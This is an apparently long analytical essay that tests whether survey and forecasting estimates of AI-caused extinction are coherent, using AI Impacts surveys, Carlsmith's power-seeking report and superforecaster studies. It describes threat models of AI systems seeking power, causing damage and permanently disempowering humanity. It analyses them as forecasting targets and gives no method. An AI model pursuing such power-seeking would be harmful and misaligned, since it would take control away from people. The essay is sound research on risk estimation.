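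The survey's example of an "extremely bad" outcome is human extinction, and disempowerment that is "similarly permanent and severe" would seem to belong in the same category. If it does, a respondent cannot coherently give extinction or such disempowerment a higher probability than they gave to "extremely bad" outcomes.

In 2023, 37.8% of respondents gave "extremely bad" a probability of 10% or more. Now take 100 typical people who got the loss-of-control question. About 51 of them gave the catastrophe 10% or more, but only about 38 gave "extremely bad" 10% or more. Even if all 38 were among the 51, that leaves 13 people who put the catastrophe at 10% or more and "extremely bad" below 10%. In general, the share of people who contradict themselves in this way is at least the first percentage minus the second:

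| Version of the catastrophe question | Gave the catastrophe 10% or more | Gave "extremely bad" 10% or more | Minimum share giving the contradictory pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances, within 100 years | 41.2% | 37.8% | 3.4% |
| AI advances | 47% | 37.8% | about 9% |
| Inability to control AI | 51.4% | 37.8% | 13.6% |

This table's weak point is that the 37.8% comes from all 2,704 people who answered the "extremely bad" question, whereas each row covers only some of them, who might have been a little more pessimistic than the rest. Since the software assigned the versions at random, the difference is unlikely to be more than about two points for the largest group and three for the others. The results in the second and third rows would hold despite a difference of that size, but the 3.4% could be close to zero.

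Adding the three groups together avoids the problem. About 1,230 people gave the catastrophe 10% or more in one version or another, and about 1,020 gave "extremely bad" 10% or more, so at least 200 of the 1,230 did not give "extremely bad" that much. Up to 74 of them might have skipped that question, which would still leave about 130 people, or 5% of those who answered a catastrophe question. If the people who skipped a question were much like everyone else, the minimum is about 230 people, or 9%.

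All this depends on the percentages using the same cutoff, because many people answer exactly 10%. If the 51.4% included those people and the 37.8% left them out, someone who said 10% both times would look incoherent. Both papers describe the catastrophe figures in one passage as the share who gave "greater than 10%", and elsewhere as the share who gave at least 10%. The 51.4% must include people who answered exactly 10%, because the median answer for loss of control was exactly 10%, and it would have been higher if 51.4% of people had answered above 10%. The chart in the 2024 version also labels all four percentages, including the one for "extremely bad", as 10% or higher.

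The 10% cutoff is just the one published for every question, and it misses many contradictions, such as giving the catastrophe 5% and "extremely bad" 2%, or 60% and 20%. A higher cutoff gives a larger minimum for the loss-of-control group. According to the 2024 version, the middle half of that group's answers spanned 29 percentage points, so the most worried quarter must have given at least 29%. Only about one respondent in ten gave "extremely bad" 25% or more. So at least roughly 15% of the group put the catastrophe at 29% or more and "extremely bad" at 25% or less.

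The means suggest that the true share is even higher. If everyone had obeyed the subset rule, the average for the catastrophe could not have exceeded the average for "extremely bad", which was 9%. The catastrophe average was between 14.4% and 19.4% in the three groups, and about 16.5% overall. The people who broke the rule must have overshot by enough to raise the overall average by 7.5 points. If they made up 15% of respondents, they overshot by an average of at least 50 points, which is hard to believe. If they made up 30%, they overshot by an average of at least 25 points.

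The gap between the means was smaller in 2022, at about four points. The mean for the catastrophe was about 18% across that year's two groups, and the mean for "extremely bad" was 14%. By 2023 the mean for "extremely bad" had dropped to 9%, and the share of respondents who gave it 10% or more had dropped from 48% to 38%, but answers to the two catastrophe questions asked in both years had hardly changed. If researchers had simply become less worried, those answers should have fallen too. People from the original two conferences gave very similar answers to the rest, so the wider pool of respondents doesn't explain the change either.

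One possible cause is the order of the questions. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports that the team changed it for 2023, so that half of the respondents rated eleven worries about AI, including misinformation and economic inequality, before they saw any mention of extinction. Thinking about milder harms first may have led them to move some of their probability from "extremely bad" to "on balance bad". This is a guess, but comparing the two halves of the 2023 sample could test it.

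### Could both answers be right?

Some of these people may not have contradicted themselves, because the two questions don't match exactly. For example, they had to assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist when answering the "extremely bad" question, but not when answering the catastrophe question.

For most people this should make the contradiction worse. Someone who thinks high-level machine intelligence would add to the danger should give a higher number when told to assume it will exist. The explanation works only for someone who thinks AI is more dangerous in a future without it. Suppose a person gives "extremely bad" 5%, gives catastrophe from AI 10%, and thinks high-level machine intelligence is 90% likely to arrive. By the law of total probability, the futures in which it arrives contribute 0.9 × 5%, or 4.5 points. The other 5.5 points must come from the remaining tenth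 of futures, so AI must cause a catastrophe in 55% of those. A person could believe this, because someone might use a weaker AI system to kill everybody before high-level machine intelligence is built. But they would have to see weaker AI as a bigger threat than machines that outdo humans at everything, and probably few AI researchers do.

Large gaps are harder to explain this way. A person who gives 10% to "extremely bad" and 30% to the catastrophe would need to see at least a 22% chance that high-level machine intelligence never arrives, even if they thought a catastrophe was certain in all those futures.

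A better explanation is that some respondents may not count disempowerment as extremely bad. A respondent might give 3% to "extremely bad", thinking only of extinction, and 15% to "on balance bad", about half of it for a future in which AI systems run the world and humans live on as something like pets. That person can coherently give 10% to extinction or disempowerment. Because the medians for the two questions are so close, Grace and colleagues suggest that most of the extremely bad outcomes respondents imagined were extinction or disempowerment. But according to the FAQ, it isn't clear which outcomes respondents had in mind, and some wrote comments about risks other than extinction.

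This explanation could account for the whole gap, at least on average. The mean probability for "on balance bad" was 18% in 2023, more than twice the 7.5-point gap. But the question is about disempowerment *similarly* permanent and severe to extinction, so respondents would have to class something about as bad as extinction as merely "on balance bad". People hurrying through a survey may well have done that, in which case they read the words differently but their probabilities were coherent.

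Judgment noise surely explains some individual cases, but it explains the overall pattern poorly. If noise affected both answers equally, about as many people would err in one direction as in the other, and the two shares would be roughly equal instead of 38% and 47%. Something must be raising the catastrophe answer or lowering the "extremely bad" answer. The question format may contribute, since a person can raise "extremely bad" only by taking probability away from the other four outcomes, while the catastrophe question is asked on its own.

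### The individual answers

AI Impacts has put the anonymous individual answers online, so nobody needs to rely on minimums. Tom Adamczewski has also reanalysed the 2023 data, and AI Impacts' *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* presents the result with open-source code. But no published analysis seems to compare each person's catastrophe answer with their answer for "extremely bad".

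Doing so would also show how much the excuses can explain. If someone's figure for the catastrophe is higher than their "extremely bad" and "on balance bad" figures combined, the point about disempowerment can't explain the difference unless they think permanent disempowerment would be neutral or good. Many respondents also estimated how likely high-level machine intelligence was to arrive by various dates, which limits how much the other excuse can explain. That check would be rough, because they made those forecasts assuming that nothing would badly disrupt science, and a catastrophe caused by weaker AI certainly would.

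The contradictions that the team did count came up while it was cleaning the data. For each milestone, such as AI folding laundry or writing a bestselling novel, respondents gave three pairs of dates and probabilities. Half of them gave probabilities for fixed dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and the other half gave dates for fixed probabilities. By the horizon rule, the probability can't fall as the date gets later. In 2023 it fell at least once for 206 of 2,752 people, or 7.5%, and in 2022 for 38 of 711, or 5.3%, according to the journal version. (The 2024 version puts the 2023 figure at 196.)

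Falling probabilities appeared in 555 of the 17,793 milestone answers from 2023, about 3%. The people who gave them did so between two and three times each on average, which looks more like a misunderstanding than a typing error. The team suspected a misunderstanding in the case of 67 people who gave falling probabilities for one milestone and, for another, three probabilities that added up to exactly 100%. They may have been dividing 100% among the dates as if each were a separate outcome.

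These numbers were all answers to a single question, where a contradiction should be easy to spot. The two questions about catastrophe came at different points in the survey and in different formats, so it would not be surprising if contradictions between them were more common. The team excluded the falling probabilities as logically impossible before calculating any results. It removed only two of the catastrophe answers, which were below 0% or above 100%, so any contradictions with "extremely bad" are still in the published medians.

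## Do people give a higher risk for a nearer date?

In AI Impacts' 2022 and 2023 surveys of AI researchers, between 5% and 8% of people forecasting milestones such as folding laundry gave a lower probability for a later date at least once. Some people almost certainly make the same mistake about extinction, but nobody seems to have counted them. In at least three studies that asked the same people about extinction by more than one date, the group's answers rise with the date, though this doesn't show that every person's answers did.

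### Risk per year and risk by a date

Plenty of people expect the danger from AI to peak at some point, perhaps in the 2030s, and then to fade. They can believe this without breaking the horizon rule, because a peak in the danger is a peak in the risk *per year*, while surveys usually ask for the total risk *by* some date. Here are the views of a hypothetical person at the start of 2027:

| Period | Risk per year | Risk for the whole period | Total risk by the end of the period |
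|---|---|---|---|
| 2027–2029 | 0.2% | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| 2030s | 1% | 9.5% | 10.1% |
| 2040s | 0.3% | 2.7% | 12.8% |
| 2050–2099 | 0.04% | 1.7% | 14.5% |

The risk per year is the chance that extinction happens in a given year if humanity has survived until then. If the yearly risks are r₁, r₂ and so on, the total after n years is

1 − (1 − r₁) × (1 − r₂) × … × (1 − rₙ)

Each bracket is the chance of surviving one year. It can't be more than 1, so adding years can only lower the chance of survival or leave it unchanged. This person thinks a year in the late 21st century is 25 times safer than a year in the 2030s, but still has to give a higher total risk by the end of the century than by 2040.

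Even if the person thought the danger would disappear in 2040, their total could not fall. It would stay at 10.1% for every later date.

### Three dates in random order

In July 2018 an intern at the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity, surveyed 395 Americans through Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. The results appeared as *Public Opinion about Existential Risk*. Each person typed the percentage chance that humans would go extinct, from any cause, in the next 50, 100 and 500 years, answering the three questions in random order.

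| | 50 years | 100 years | 500 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 1% | 5% | 20% |
| Mean | 8% | 16% | 29% |
| Share who answered 0% | 34% | 20% | 7% |
| Share who answered 50% or more | 6% | 13% | 30% |

In every row, the estimate rises as the period gets longer, as it should. The survey form accepted numbers above 100, so it doesn't seem to have blocked answers that fell over longer periods. The intern dropped everyone who had typed a number above 100, but reports no check for falling answers.

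The table puts only a loose limit on how many people gave a higher risk for the nearer date. The 134 people who gave 0% for 50 years could not go lower for 100 years, and at least 55 of them must have gone higher, because only 79 people gave 0% for 100 years. But the table is consistent with nearly all of the other 261 giving a lower number for 100 years than for 50. The real number is surely far smaller, since people would have to get the order wrong on purpose for it to come close to that.

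Rounding may also hide some contradictions. Only 5% of people typed a number between 0% and 1% for the 50-year question, so most people were probably thinking in whole numbers. Someone who rounded to whole numbers would have typed 0 for both questions even if they leaned towards 0.4% for 50 years and 0.2% for 100.

The medians would be coherent but a little strange as one person's view. They imply a risk of about 0.02% a year for the first 50 years, 0.08% a year for the next 50, and 0.04% a year for the 400 after that. In the online comments, one reader pointed out this rise and fall and guessed that it came from how people choose numbers, which seems likely. People tend to pick numbers like 1, 5 and 20 when they have no worked-out view, and 49 participants volunteered that they rarely or never thought about human extinction.

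### AI within 10 years and within 50

In an online poll in April 2023, the research organisation Rethink Priorities asked 2,444 Americans how likely AI was to cause human extinction within the next 10 years and within the next 50. Respondents chose from verbal options instead of giving percentages. After adjustment to match the US population, 66% chose "not at all likely" for 10 years and 46% chose it for 50. The share who chose "moderately likely" or higher was 9% for 10 years and 22% for 50.

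At least a fifth of people must have chosen the bottom option for 10 years and a higher one for 50. The two-thirds who chose the bottom option for 10 years could not go lower for 50, so at most about a third can have given the longer period a lower rating. These limits are approximate because the percentages are estimates for the whole population, not counts of respondents. Rethink Priorities does not report how many people gave the longer period a lower rating. It also excluded people who failed attention checks, and they may well have been the most likely to contradict themselves.

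Verbal options are a poor test of the horizon rule. A person who thinks the risk is 3% within 10 years and 1% within 50 has contradicted themselves, but may choose "only slightly likely" both times. Someone else may think 5% is a very high risk for 10 years but a modest one for 50, and so might choose a stronger word for 10 years even though their probabilities are consistent.

### The tournament's forecasts for 2030, 2050 and 2100

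The participants in the 2022 persuasion tournament gave percentages for three dates. These are the medians for extinction caused by AI, which Hadshar reports for the first two groups:

| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Public | 0.001% | 1% | 2% |

The AI experts' medians imply that the yearly risk peaks before 2050. They rise by about 0.054 percentage points a year between 2030 and 2050, but by only 0.038 a year in the second half of the century. The superforecasters' medians rise by 0.0015 points a year in the first period and 0.007 in the second, which implies that the yearly risk is still growing after 2050. Both sets of medians are consistent with the horizon rule.

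Some of the tournament's forecasters did break the rule on at least one question, if a participant's memory is right. Commenting online after the results came out, this person recalled "a shocking number of really dumb answers", such as a higher probability for 2030 than for 2050. The participant didn't say which questions these were, and they may not have been about AI. But the tournament's website apparently accepted probabilities that fell for later dates. The participant hoped the organisers had filtered such answers out. The Forecasting Research Institute's notes on its public data mention a handful of forecasts lost to timing errors on the website, but not the removal of answers like these, so any that nobody corrected are probably still in the medians.

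Forecasters could see their teammates' numbers after the first stage, so somebody may have pointed out the worst mistakes in time for them to be fixed. A count of these mistakes would be more informative if it separated out the first stage, when people worked alone.

Contradictions should be most common among people who expect the danger to come early. If someone really puts the risk at 18% by 2050 and 20% by 2100, 90% of the risk falls before 2050, so a small error can reverse the order of the two estimates. Under the model of judgment noise used earlier for AI's share of the total risk, this person has a 43% chance of giving a higher risk for 2050 than for 2100. The chance is about 4% for someone whose views match the AI experts' medians of 1.1% and 3%, and almost zero for someone who matches the superforecasters' 0.03% and 0.38%.

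A survey after the tournament asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence had arrived by 2070, and to give the probability of human extinction by 2100 and by 2200. The two estimates were much closer together than the earlier pair, with medians of 1% and 3% for the superforecasters and 6% and 7% for the experts. Under the noise model, someone who really believed 6% and 7% would have about a 40% chance of giving the nearer date the higher number. That is probably too high for two questions this similar, since a person who has just typed 6% is unlikely to forget it before reaching the next one. Even so, these 23 experts' answers would be a good place to look for such reversals.

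### Later studies

More recent studies with questions about several dates are hard to find as of late 2026. The 2023 survey of AI researchers had one question about catastrophe within 100 years and another with no time limit, but different people answered them. Kestin and Soares asked their Harvard audience the same question before and after the 2026 event, but it named no date.

The closest thing to a newer test is a follow-up to the tournament that brought together people worried about AI and sceptics. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the two groups were about 20 percentage points apart on the chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100. They were much closer on whether AI would do severe harm over the next thousand years, with medians of 40% for the worried group and 30% for the sceptics. Severe harm included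 extinction, a major fall in population, and very low self-reported well-being.

The thousand-year question covers a longer period than the other and a wider range of outcomes, and both differences should push the answer up. A person could therefore have overlooked the later date and still given the thousand-year question the higher number, because it included more kinds of harm. A lower number for the thousand years would be harder to justify, though it could be coherent for someone who expects AI to take power permanently and keep everybody comfortable. The Forecasting Research Institute has published the anonymous data from this project too, so anybody can check the answers.

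### How the form changes the answers

The number of contradictions a study finds will depend a good deal on how it presents the questions. If all the dates are on one screen, people can see their earlier answers while they type the next one, and most will notice if they give a later date a lower risk. The form can also reject such an answer. The data will then contain no contradictions, but only because the software made people change an answer, and nobody will know how many had to.

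Spreading the questions out gives a better idea of what people would say about each date on its own. The 2018 survey did this to some extent, since a question about confidence followed each estimate. But that question repeated the person's estimate ("How confident are you that there is a 1% chance…"), which must have made the estimate easier to remember when the next date came up.

People also have more chances to contradict themselves when a survey asks about more dates. Suppose a person ignores the dates and types a different number at random for each one. They will get the order wrong half the time with two dates and five times out of six with three, because only one of the six possible orders is correct. Few people are that careless, but even a careful person is more likely to make a mistake when there are more dates.

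The order of the questions probably affects the size of the answers more than the number of contradictions. A person who starts with 50 years and says 10% can still give any answer from 10% to 100% for the later dates. Someone who starts with 500 years and says 10% has to keep the other two answers between 0% and 10%. Both can easily avoid contradicting themselves, but their estimates for the same date may be very different.

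In the comments on *Public Opinion about Existential Risk*, one reader wondered whether people had adjusted their three answers to look reasonable next to each other, and suggested asking a separate group about each date. Another replied that the existing data could settle the question. Because the order was random, an analyst could keep only each person's first answer, which would leave three groups of about 130 people who had not yet seen the other dates. If the first answers rise much less steeply with later dates than the full set does, much of the consistency came from people comparing their answers. The first reader then asked whether the website let people go back. If it did, people may have changed some of their first answers after seeing the other dates.

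Letting people change earlier answers should reduce contradictions in any survey, since they can fix a number once they realise that it clashes with a later answer. The tournament gave people months to do this, but in that time they could also raise their forecast for 2050 and forget to update the one for 2100.

### Forecasts of human-level AI

Researchers who study when AI will match human abilities have had to take falling probabilities more seriously, because they turn each person's answers into a curve that rises over time. Respondents usually give three points on the curve. People can make the same mistake when a survey fixes the probabilities and asks for years. Someone who gives a 10% chance within 30 years and a 50% chance within 20 has broken the horizon rule, because the chance can't be lower for the longer period.

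For *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues surveyed machine-learning researchers in 2019 and excluded the 12 whose probabilities did not rise for later years, about 4% of the 310 who had answered the forecasting questions. If "rise" was meant strictly, a few of the 12 may only have given the same probability for two dates, which is coherent.

Grace and colleagues were more lenient in 2023 and removed the falling answers but kept the people who gave them. They also removed these people's sets of three probabilities that added up to exactly 100%, in case the person had been dividing 100% among the dates.

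Fitting a curve to each person's answers can hide the ones that fall as the date gets later, unless the analyst removes them first. In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) fitted a curve called a gamma distribution to each person's three points from the 2016 survey. This type of curve can only go up. If someone gives 40% for 10 years, 30% for 20 and 60% for 50, the best-fitting gamma curve passes through roughly 33%, 41% and 56%, which replaces the person's contradictory answers with a coherent forecast they never made.

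The fitted curve also distorts some coherent answers. Zhang and colleagues point out that it always reaches 100% eventually, which is wrong for anyone who thinks human-level AI may never arrive. A person who gives 10% for all three dates follows the horizon rule, but the curve still implies that they expect human-level AI eventually.

The clearest violation of the horizon rule in these surveys is between the two question formats. In the 2023 survey, a randomly assigned half of the sample gave years for fixed probabilities, and on average they put a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence 17 years away. The other half gave probabilities for fixed years, and their average reached 50% only after 34 years, so it must have been below 50% at 20 years. The first half therefore gave a higher probability for 17 years than the second half gave for 20. Nobody answered in both formats, so this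 doesn't prove that any individual was incoherent. But if everyone had one settled view and reported it accurately in either format, the two halves should have given nearly the same average.

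## Do conditional answers agree with unconditional ones?

Conditional answers usually agree with unconditional ones, though often because people calculated one answer from the others or because researchers asked them to change answers that clashed. The best evidence comes from two groups of reviewers who estimated the probability of each of six steps towards an AI catastrophe, and then of the whole sequence. Their individual answers are public, and 26 people gave a complete set. By the chain rule, the overall figure should be the product of the other six. For 21 people it is, allowing for rounding. The other five gave overall figures ranging from a quarter too low to 700 times too high.

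### Carlsmith's six premises

In 2021 Joseph Carlsmith, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, wrote a report on whether AI systems that seek power could cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. He split the argument into six premises and gave each a probability, assuming all the earlier ones were true.

| Premise (all by 2070) | Probability, given the earlier ones | Probability of getting this far |
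|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that are highly capable, make plans and understand their strategic situation | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that don't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that do but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some systems in use seek power in very harmful ways, causing (say) over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
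| 5. The power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. This disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The product of 5.1% matches the figure of about 5% that Carlsmith gave for the whole argument.

Twelve reviewers then gave their own estimates, and nine of them put a number on every premise:

| Reviewer | Product of the six answers | Stated overall probability |
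|---|---|---|
| Thorstad | 0.000022% | 0.00002% |
| Garfinkel | 0.41% | 0.4% |
| Aschenbrenner | 0.52% | 0.5% |
| Anonymous reviewer | 2.3% | 2% |
| Tarsney | 3.5% | 3.5% |
| Nanda | 9.0% | 9% |
| Levinstein | 11.4% | 12% |
| Lifland | 30% | 30% |
| Kokotajlo | 44% | 65% |

These people's estimates of the danger differ by a factor of over a million, yet all but one person's estimates follow the chain rule almost exactly.

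### Did they believe the product or just calculate it?

The close fit mostly shows that the reviewers got their overall figures by multiplying their answers for the premises. Lifland's written review includes the whole calculation, from 65% × 90% to the final 30%. Thorstad's overall figure is one in five million, and nobody can distinguish that from one in a million by intuition. According to the public table of answers, the overall figures were not necessarily calculated from the premises, but eight people would be very unlikely to come this close by intuition alone.

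A person who multiplies their probabilities for the six premises and accepts the product as their overall estimate has given seven coherent answers. But the table can't show what overall risk they would have given if nobody had asked about the premises, or whether anyone disliked the product and went back to change a premise. A better test would ask for the overall probability first, preferably a few weeks before asking about the premises.

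The precise match can also make the estimates look more certain than they are. Carlsmith called his 5% highly unstable and gave a range from 0.1% to 40%. Coherent answers could produce either extreme, since six answers of 32% multiply to about 0.1% and six of 86% multiply to about 40%.

### Could other routes explain Kokotajlo's 65%?

The total probability of catastrophe can be higher than the product, since some routes to catastrophe don't need all six premises. For example, people might build dangerous systems out of scientific curiosity, even without strong incentives.

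Two people in the table gave a separate number for each of these events. Carlsmith said he would add a percentage point or two to his 5% to cover power-seeking AI that didn't fit the premises. Lifland gave 30% for the six premises and 35–40% for any existential catastrophe caused by AI.

Kokotajlo gave only one overall figure, 65%, and it isn't clear which event it refers to. The question on the review form was about scenarios in which all six premises are true. That excludes other routes to doom, so 65% would contradict the 44%. But the public table labels the column as the overall probability of doom by 2070. In that case the two figures are consistent, because other routes could account for the remaining 21 points.

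It is hard to find 21 points elsewhere, however, if the catastrophe still has to come from power-seeking AI. Carlsmith pointed out that nearly any catastrophe of this kind would make premises 4 to 6 true. Premise 1 has to be true as well, or the systems wouldn't exist. That leaves futures in which premise 2 or premise 3 fails. Kokotajlo's answers give those futures a probability of 25%:

0.77 × 0.10 + 0.77 × 0.90 × 0.25 = 0.25

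Adding 21 points would require a catastrophe in about 86% of the futures where premise 2 or 3 fails. But Kokotajlo's last three answers imply only an 84% chance of catastrophe when both premises are true. He would have to think that catastrophe was slightly more likely if safe systems were fairly easy to build, or if nobody had much reason to build dangerous ones. Carlsmith's extra point or two requires a catastrophe in only 2–5% of the futures where premise 2 or 3 fails, compared with 25% of those where both are true.

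Kokotajlo's overall estimate is higher than the product of his conditional ones, probably because he didn't trust the product. A summary of his review lists the multiple-stage fallacy as a worry, rather than deliberate misuse of AI, which could also explain some of the gap.

### Do people set every step too low?

The *multiple-stage fallacy* is the supposed mistake of splitting an event into many steps and giving each step too low a probability, which makes the product far too low. Nate Soares, another of the twelve reviewers, raised the point that people might do this because very high probabilities feel overconfident. People may also not take the conditions seriously enough. When they estimate premise 5, they should be imagining a world where AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage, rather than the present one.

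Small errors compound quickly when the answers are multiplied. Six answers of 90% multiply to 53%, while six answers of 98% multiply to 89%. If Kokotajlo had halved his doubt about each premise, raising 90% to 95%, 77% to 88.5% and so on, his product would have been 67%, just above the overall figure he gave.

This defence can explain why the answers don't match, but it doesn't make them coherent. If the probabilities for the steps are too low, the person should raise them. Until then, at least one of the seven answers must be wrong, and the fallacy is only a reason to think the error is in the steps.

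Carlsmith agreed that the worry was reasonable but still wanted to split claims into parts, because people who consider only the whole claim may overlook how many things have to be true. An appendix to his report restates the argument with fewer premises, and also as an argument that catastrophe *won't* happen. Soares favoured something like the second version. On his view, survival requires many things to go right, so the long chain of probabilities should lead to survival rather than catastrophe.

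In the online discussion of the report, one forecaster defended the usual method from experience, writing that people forecasting wars and political crises tend to overestimate the chance of something dramatic, and that going through the steps usually lowers their estimates. People can also make the opposite mistake by listing several routes to a disaster, finding each not too improbable, and concluding that the disaster is likely.

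Nobody knows the true probabilities, so the reviewers' answers can't settle who is right. Asking the same people to estimate both the chain that leads to catastrophe and the chain that leads to survival would at least show how much the choice of chain matters. If the two results added up to much more or less than 100%, people would have to change some of their answers.

### The superforecasters' answers

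Good Judgment, a company that runs forecasting projects with superforecasters, later had 21 of them review Carlsmith's report. It classed ten of them as AI experts. Their form was nearly the same as the earlier reviewers' but added a question about the multiple-stage fallacy, so they had a chance to consider the problem.

The individual answers from September 2022 are public. Three people left out an answer or gave an overall figure too vague to check, and a fourth person's row is an average of two sets of answers. Of the other 17, 13 gave an overall probability that matches their product. These are the four who didn't:

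| Superforecaster | Answers to premises 1–6 | Product | Stated overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI expert 4 | 67.5%, 72%, 70%, 7%, 5%, 6% | 0.007% | 5% |
| AI expert 9 | 90%, 80%, 95%, 40%, 15%, 10% | 0.4% | 15% |
| Non-expert 1 | 60%, 95%, 50%, 50%, 20%, 98% | 2.8% | 5% |
| Non-expert 6 | 85%, 95%, 100%, 100%, 20%, 99% | 16% | 12% |

Non-expert 6's mismatch is the smallest but the hardest to justify. This person's overall probability of catastrophe is below the product of their step probabilities, and other routes to catastrophe can only put it above the product. The multiple-stage fallacy can't explain the gap either, since correcting for it would raise the step probabilities and widen it.

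The two AI experts probably misunderstood the later questions. Expert 4's last three answers are all close to the overall 5%, as if the expert were answering "how likely is it that things get this far?" instead of "how likely is this step, given the others?" Taken literally, the answers would mean that over 99% of the risk lies outside Carlsmith's premises.

Four of the five people who broke the chain rule, including Kokotajlo, gave an overall figure above their product. The multiple-stage fallacy would produce this pattern, but so would other routes to catastrophe or the misunderstanding. Five people are too few to tell these explanations apart.

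### Why the medians don't multiply

In May 2023, after debating on a shared platform with some additional superforecasters, the group made its final forecasts. Good Judgment published the medians:

| | September 2022 | May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Premise 1 | 67.5% | 80% |
| Premise 2 | 85% | 90% |
| Premise 3 | 50% | 58% |
| Premise 4 | 30% | 25% |
| Premise 5 | 13.5% | 5% |
| Premise 6 | 76.5% | 40% |
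| Product of the medians | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| Median overall probability | 0.3% | 1% |

The group's final median for the whole chain was five times the product of its medians for the steps, which looks clearly incoherent. In September 2022, however, the product was instead the larger figure, at three times the median overall probability, even though most individuals had multiplied correctly.

The median answer for each premise can come from a different person. Among the 17 people with complete September answers, the median of their individual products is 0.23%, close to their median overall answer of 0.3%. So most of the threefold gap came from taking medians before multiplying.

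The fivefold gap in May 2023 could have the same cause. People may also have raised their overall figures after hearing the others' arguments, without revisiting the premises. The public table has no individual answers from that round, so it can't show whether any one person's estimates were incoherent.

### Does 6% by 2200 fit with 1% by 2070?

In the same final round, the superforecasters gave a median probability of 40% that artificial general intelligence would exist by 2070. Assuming it did, they gave a 6% chance that losing control of it would cause extinction or drastically curtail humanity's future by 2200. By the chain rule, the probability of both is 0.4 × 6%, or 2.4%. This may seem to contradict the 1% for Carlsmith's catastrophe.

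It doesn't, because the 2.4% covers another 130 years. It also covers any way of losing control, whether or not Carlsmith's six premises hold. Both differences should make the 2.4% figure higher.

The 1% does set a lower limit on the conditional answer. If Carlsmith's catastrophe requires artificial general intelligence by 2070, the whole 1% must fall within the 40% of futures that have it by then. The risk by 2070 in those futures is then at least 2.5%. The risk by 2200 can't be lower than that, so an answer of 2% would have been incoherent. The actual answer of 6% is 3.5 points above the minimum, which leaves room for catastrophes that happen after 2070 or by other routes.

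Even the 2.5% limit may be too strict. The group thought it 80% likely that Carlsmith's kind of AI would be feasible by 2070, twice the probability it gave to artificial general intelligence existing by then. Some members may therefore have thought that a system could cause a catastrophe without counting as artificial general intelligence. This analysis treats the group's medians as one person's beliefs, and one person could hold them all without contradiction.

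### Warning events and extinction

It is harder to test whether people's estimates follow the law of total probability, because researchers rarely ask for all the probabilities it involves. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) came close to doing so in *Conditional Trees*, a study for the Forecasting Research Institute. They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters about the events that would most change their estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. They counted a fall in the world population to under 5,000 as extinction, as in the institute's 2022 tournament.

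The team turned the interviews into 75 forecasting questions. One was whether AI systems would stop many people from voting, travelling or using their money by 2030. Eight superforecasters who were sceptical of AI risk answered the most promising questions in a longer survey, and 11 worried experts each answered a few. The superforecasters put the risk of extinction from AI at 0.25% on average, and the experts at 17%.

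For each warning event, people gave three numbers: the overall risk of extinction, the probability of the event, and the risk of extinction if the event happened. Nobody had to estimate the risk if the event *didn't* happen, because the other three numbers determine it. With U for extinction from AI and C for the warning event,

P(U | not C) = [P(U) − P(U | C) × P(C)] ÷ [1 − P(C)]

This saved people some work, but it also means that the numbers nearly always satisfy the law of total probability, because the fourth is whatever value makes the other three fit. A contradiction shows up only when that value is below 0% or above 100%.

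One superforecaster's answers came fairly close to contradicting each other. This person put the risk of extinction at 0.1% overall, but at 10% if AI systems shut people out of ordinary life. They gave that event a probability of only 0.5%, so it accounted for 0.05 percentage points, or half of the total risk. At 2%, it would have accounted for 0.2 points, which contradicts a total of 0.1%.

### How often did the numbers clash?

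Conditional answers often disagreed with unconditional ones at first, though McCaslin and colleagues give no count. They report that forecasters struggled to make their conditional answers coherent, and that these answers implied a higher probability for extinction *and* the warning event together than for extinction alone, which breaks the subset rule.

The survey software checked for this mistake and prompted people to revise their answers. If the new answers to a question still clashed, people could continue, and the researchers contacted them afterwards. People were also supposed to be able to review all their answers at the end of each part, but a programming error prevented some from doing so, and the team had them check by hand. The final data are therefore the answers people gave after several reminders to be coherent, and the researchers don't report how many people needed one.

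The check covered only one kind of contradiction. Suppose someone gives extinction a 65% chance overall, a warning event a 50% chance, and extinction only a 10% chance if the event happens. Futures with the event contribute 5 percentage points of risk, less than the overall 65, so the answers pass. But the other 60 points would have to come from the half of futures without the event, where the risk would have to be 120%. Only people with high overall estimates can make this mistake, so it can't have affected the sceptical superforecasters.

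The only count comes from the interviews. One of the 24 interviewees gave incoherent probabilities for three events, so the researchers left those events out of one calculation. The interviewers had asked only for events with at least a 10% chance, not how likely each one was, and later wrote that they should have asked. Someone could say that an event with a 10% chance would make extinction up to ten times as likely without contradicting themselves. The average increase was less than twofold, so very few interviewees could have failed this test.

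The superforecasters' answers also changed a lot between surveys. They had answered most of the same questions two months earlier, spending about a minute on each instead of the 20 minutes suggested for the main survey. For events due by 2030, the correlation between their first and second answers was 0.37 for the probability of the event and 0.2 for the risk of extinction if it happened. (A correlation of 1 would mean the answers moved together perfectly, and 0 that they were unrelated.) For later events, the correlations were 0.5 and 0.92. Some of the changes must reflect careful thought replacing snap judgments, and the team had also reworded a few questions.

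Judgment noise could easily produce contradictions here, because three uncertain numbers have to be consistent with each other. If each is as noisy as the earlier model assumed for the risk from AI, a person who really thinks half of the risk depends on a warning event would have about a 16% chance of giving an impossible set of answers.

### Impossible averages from possible answers

Averaging can create a contradiction even when the researchers have removed contradictions from each person's answers. On average, the superforecasters gave a 16% chance that AI systems would shut people out of ordinary life by 2030, and said this would make extinction 13.4 times as likely. If one person held both views, the event would account for 0.16 × 13.4 ≈ 2.1 times the total risk of extinction, which is impossible.

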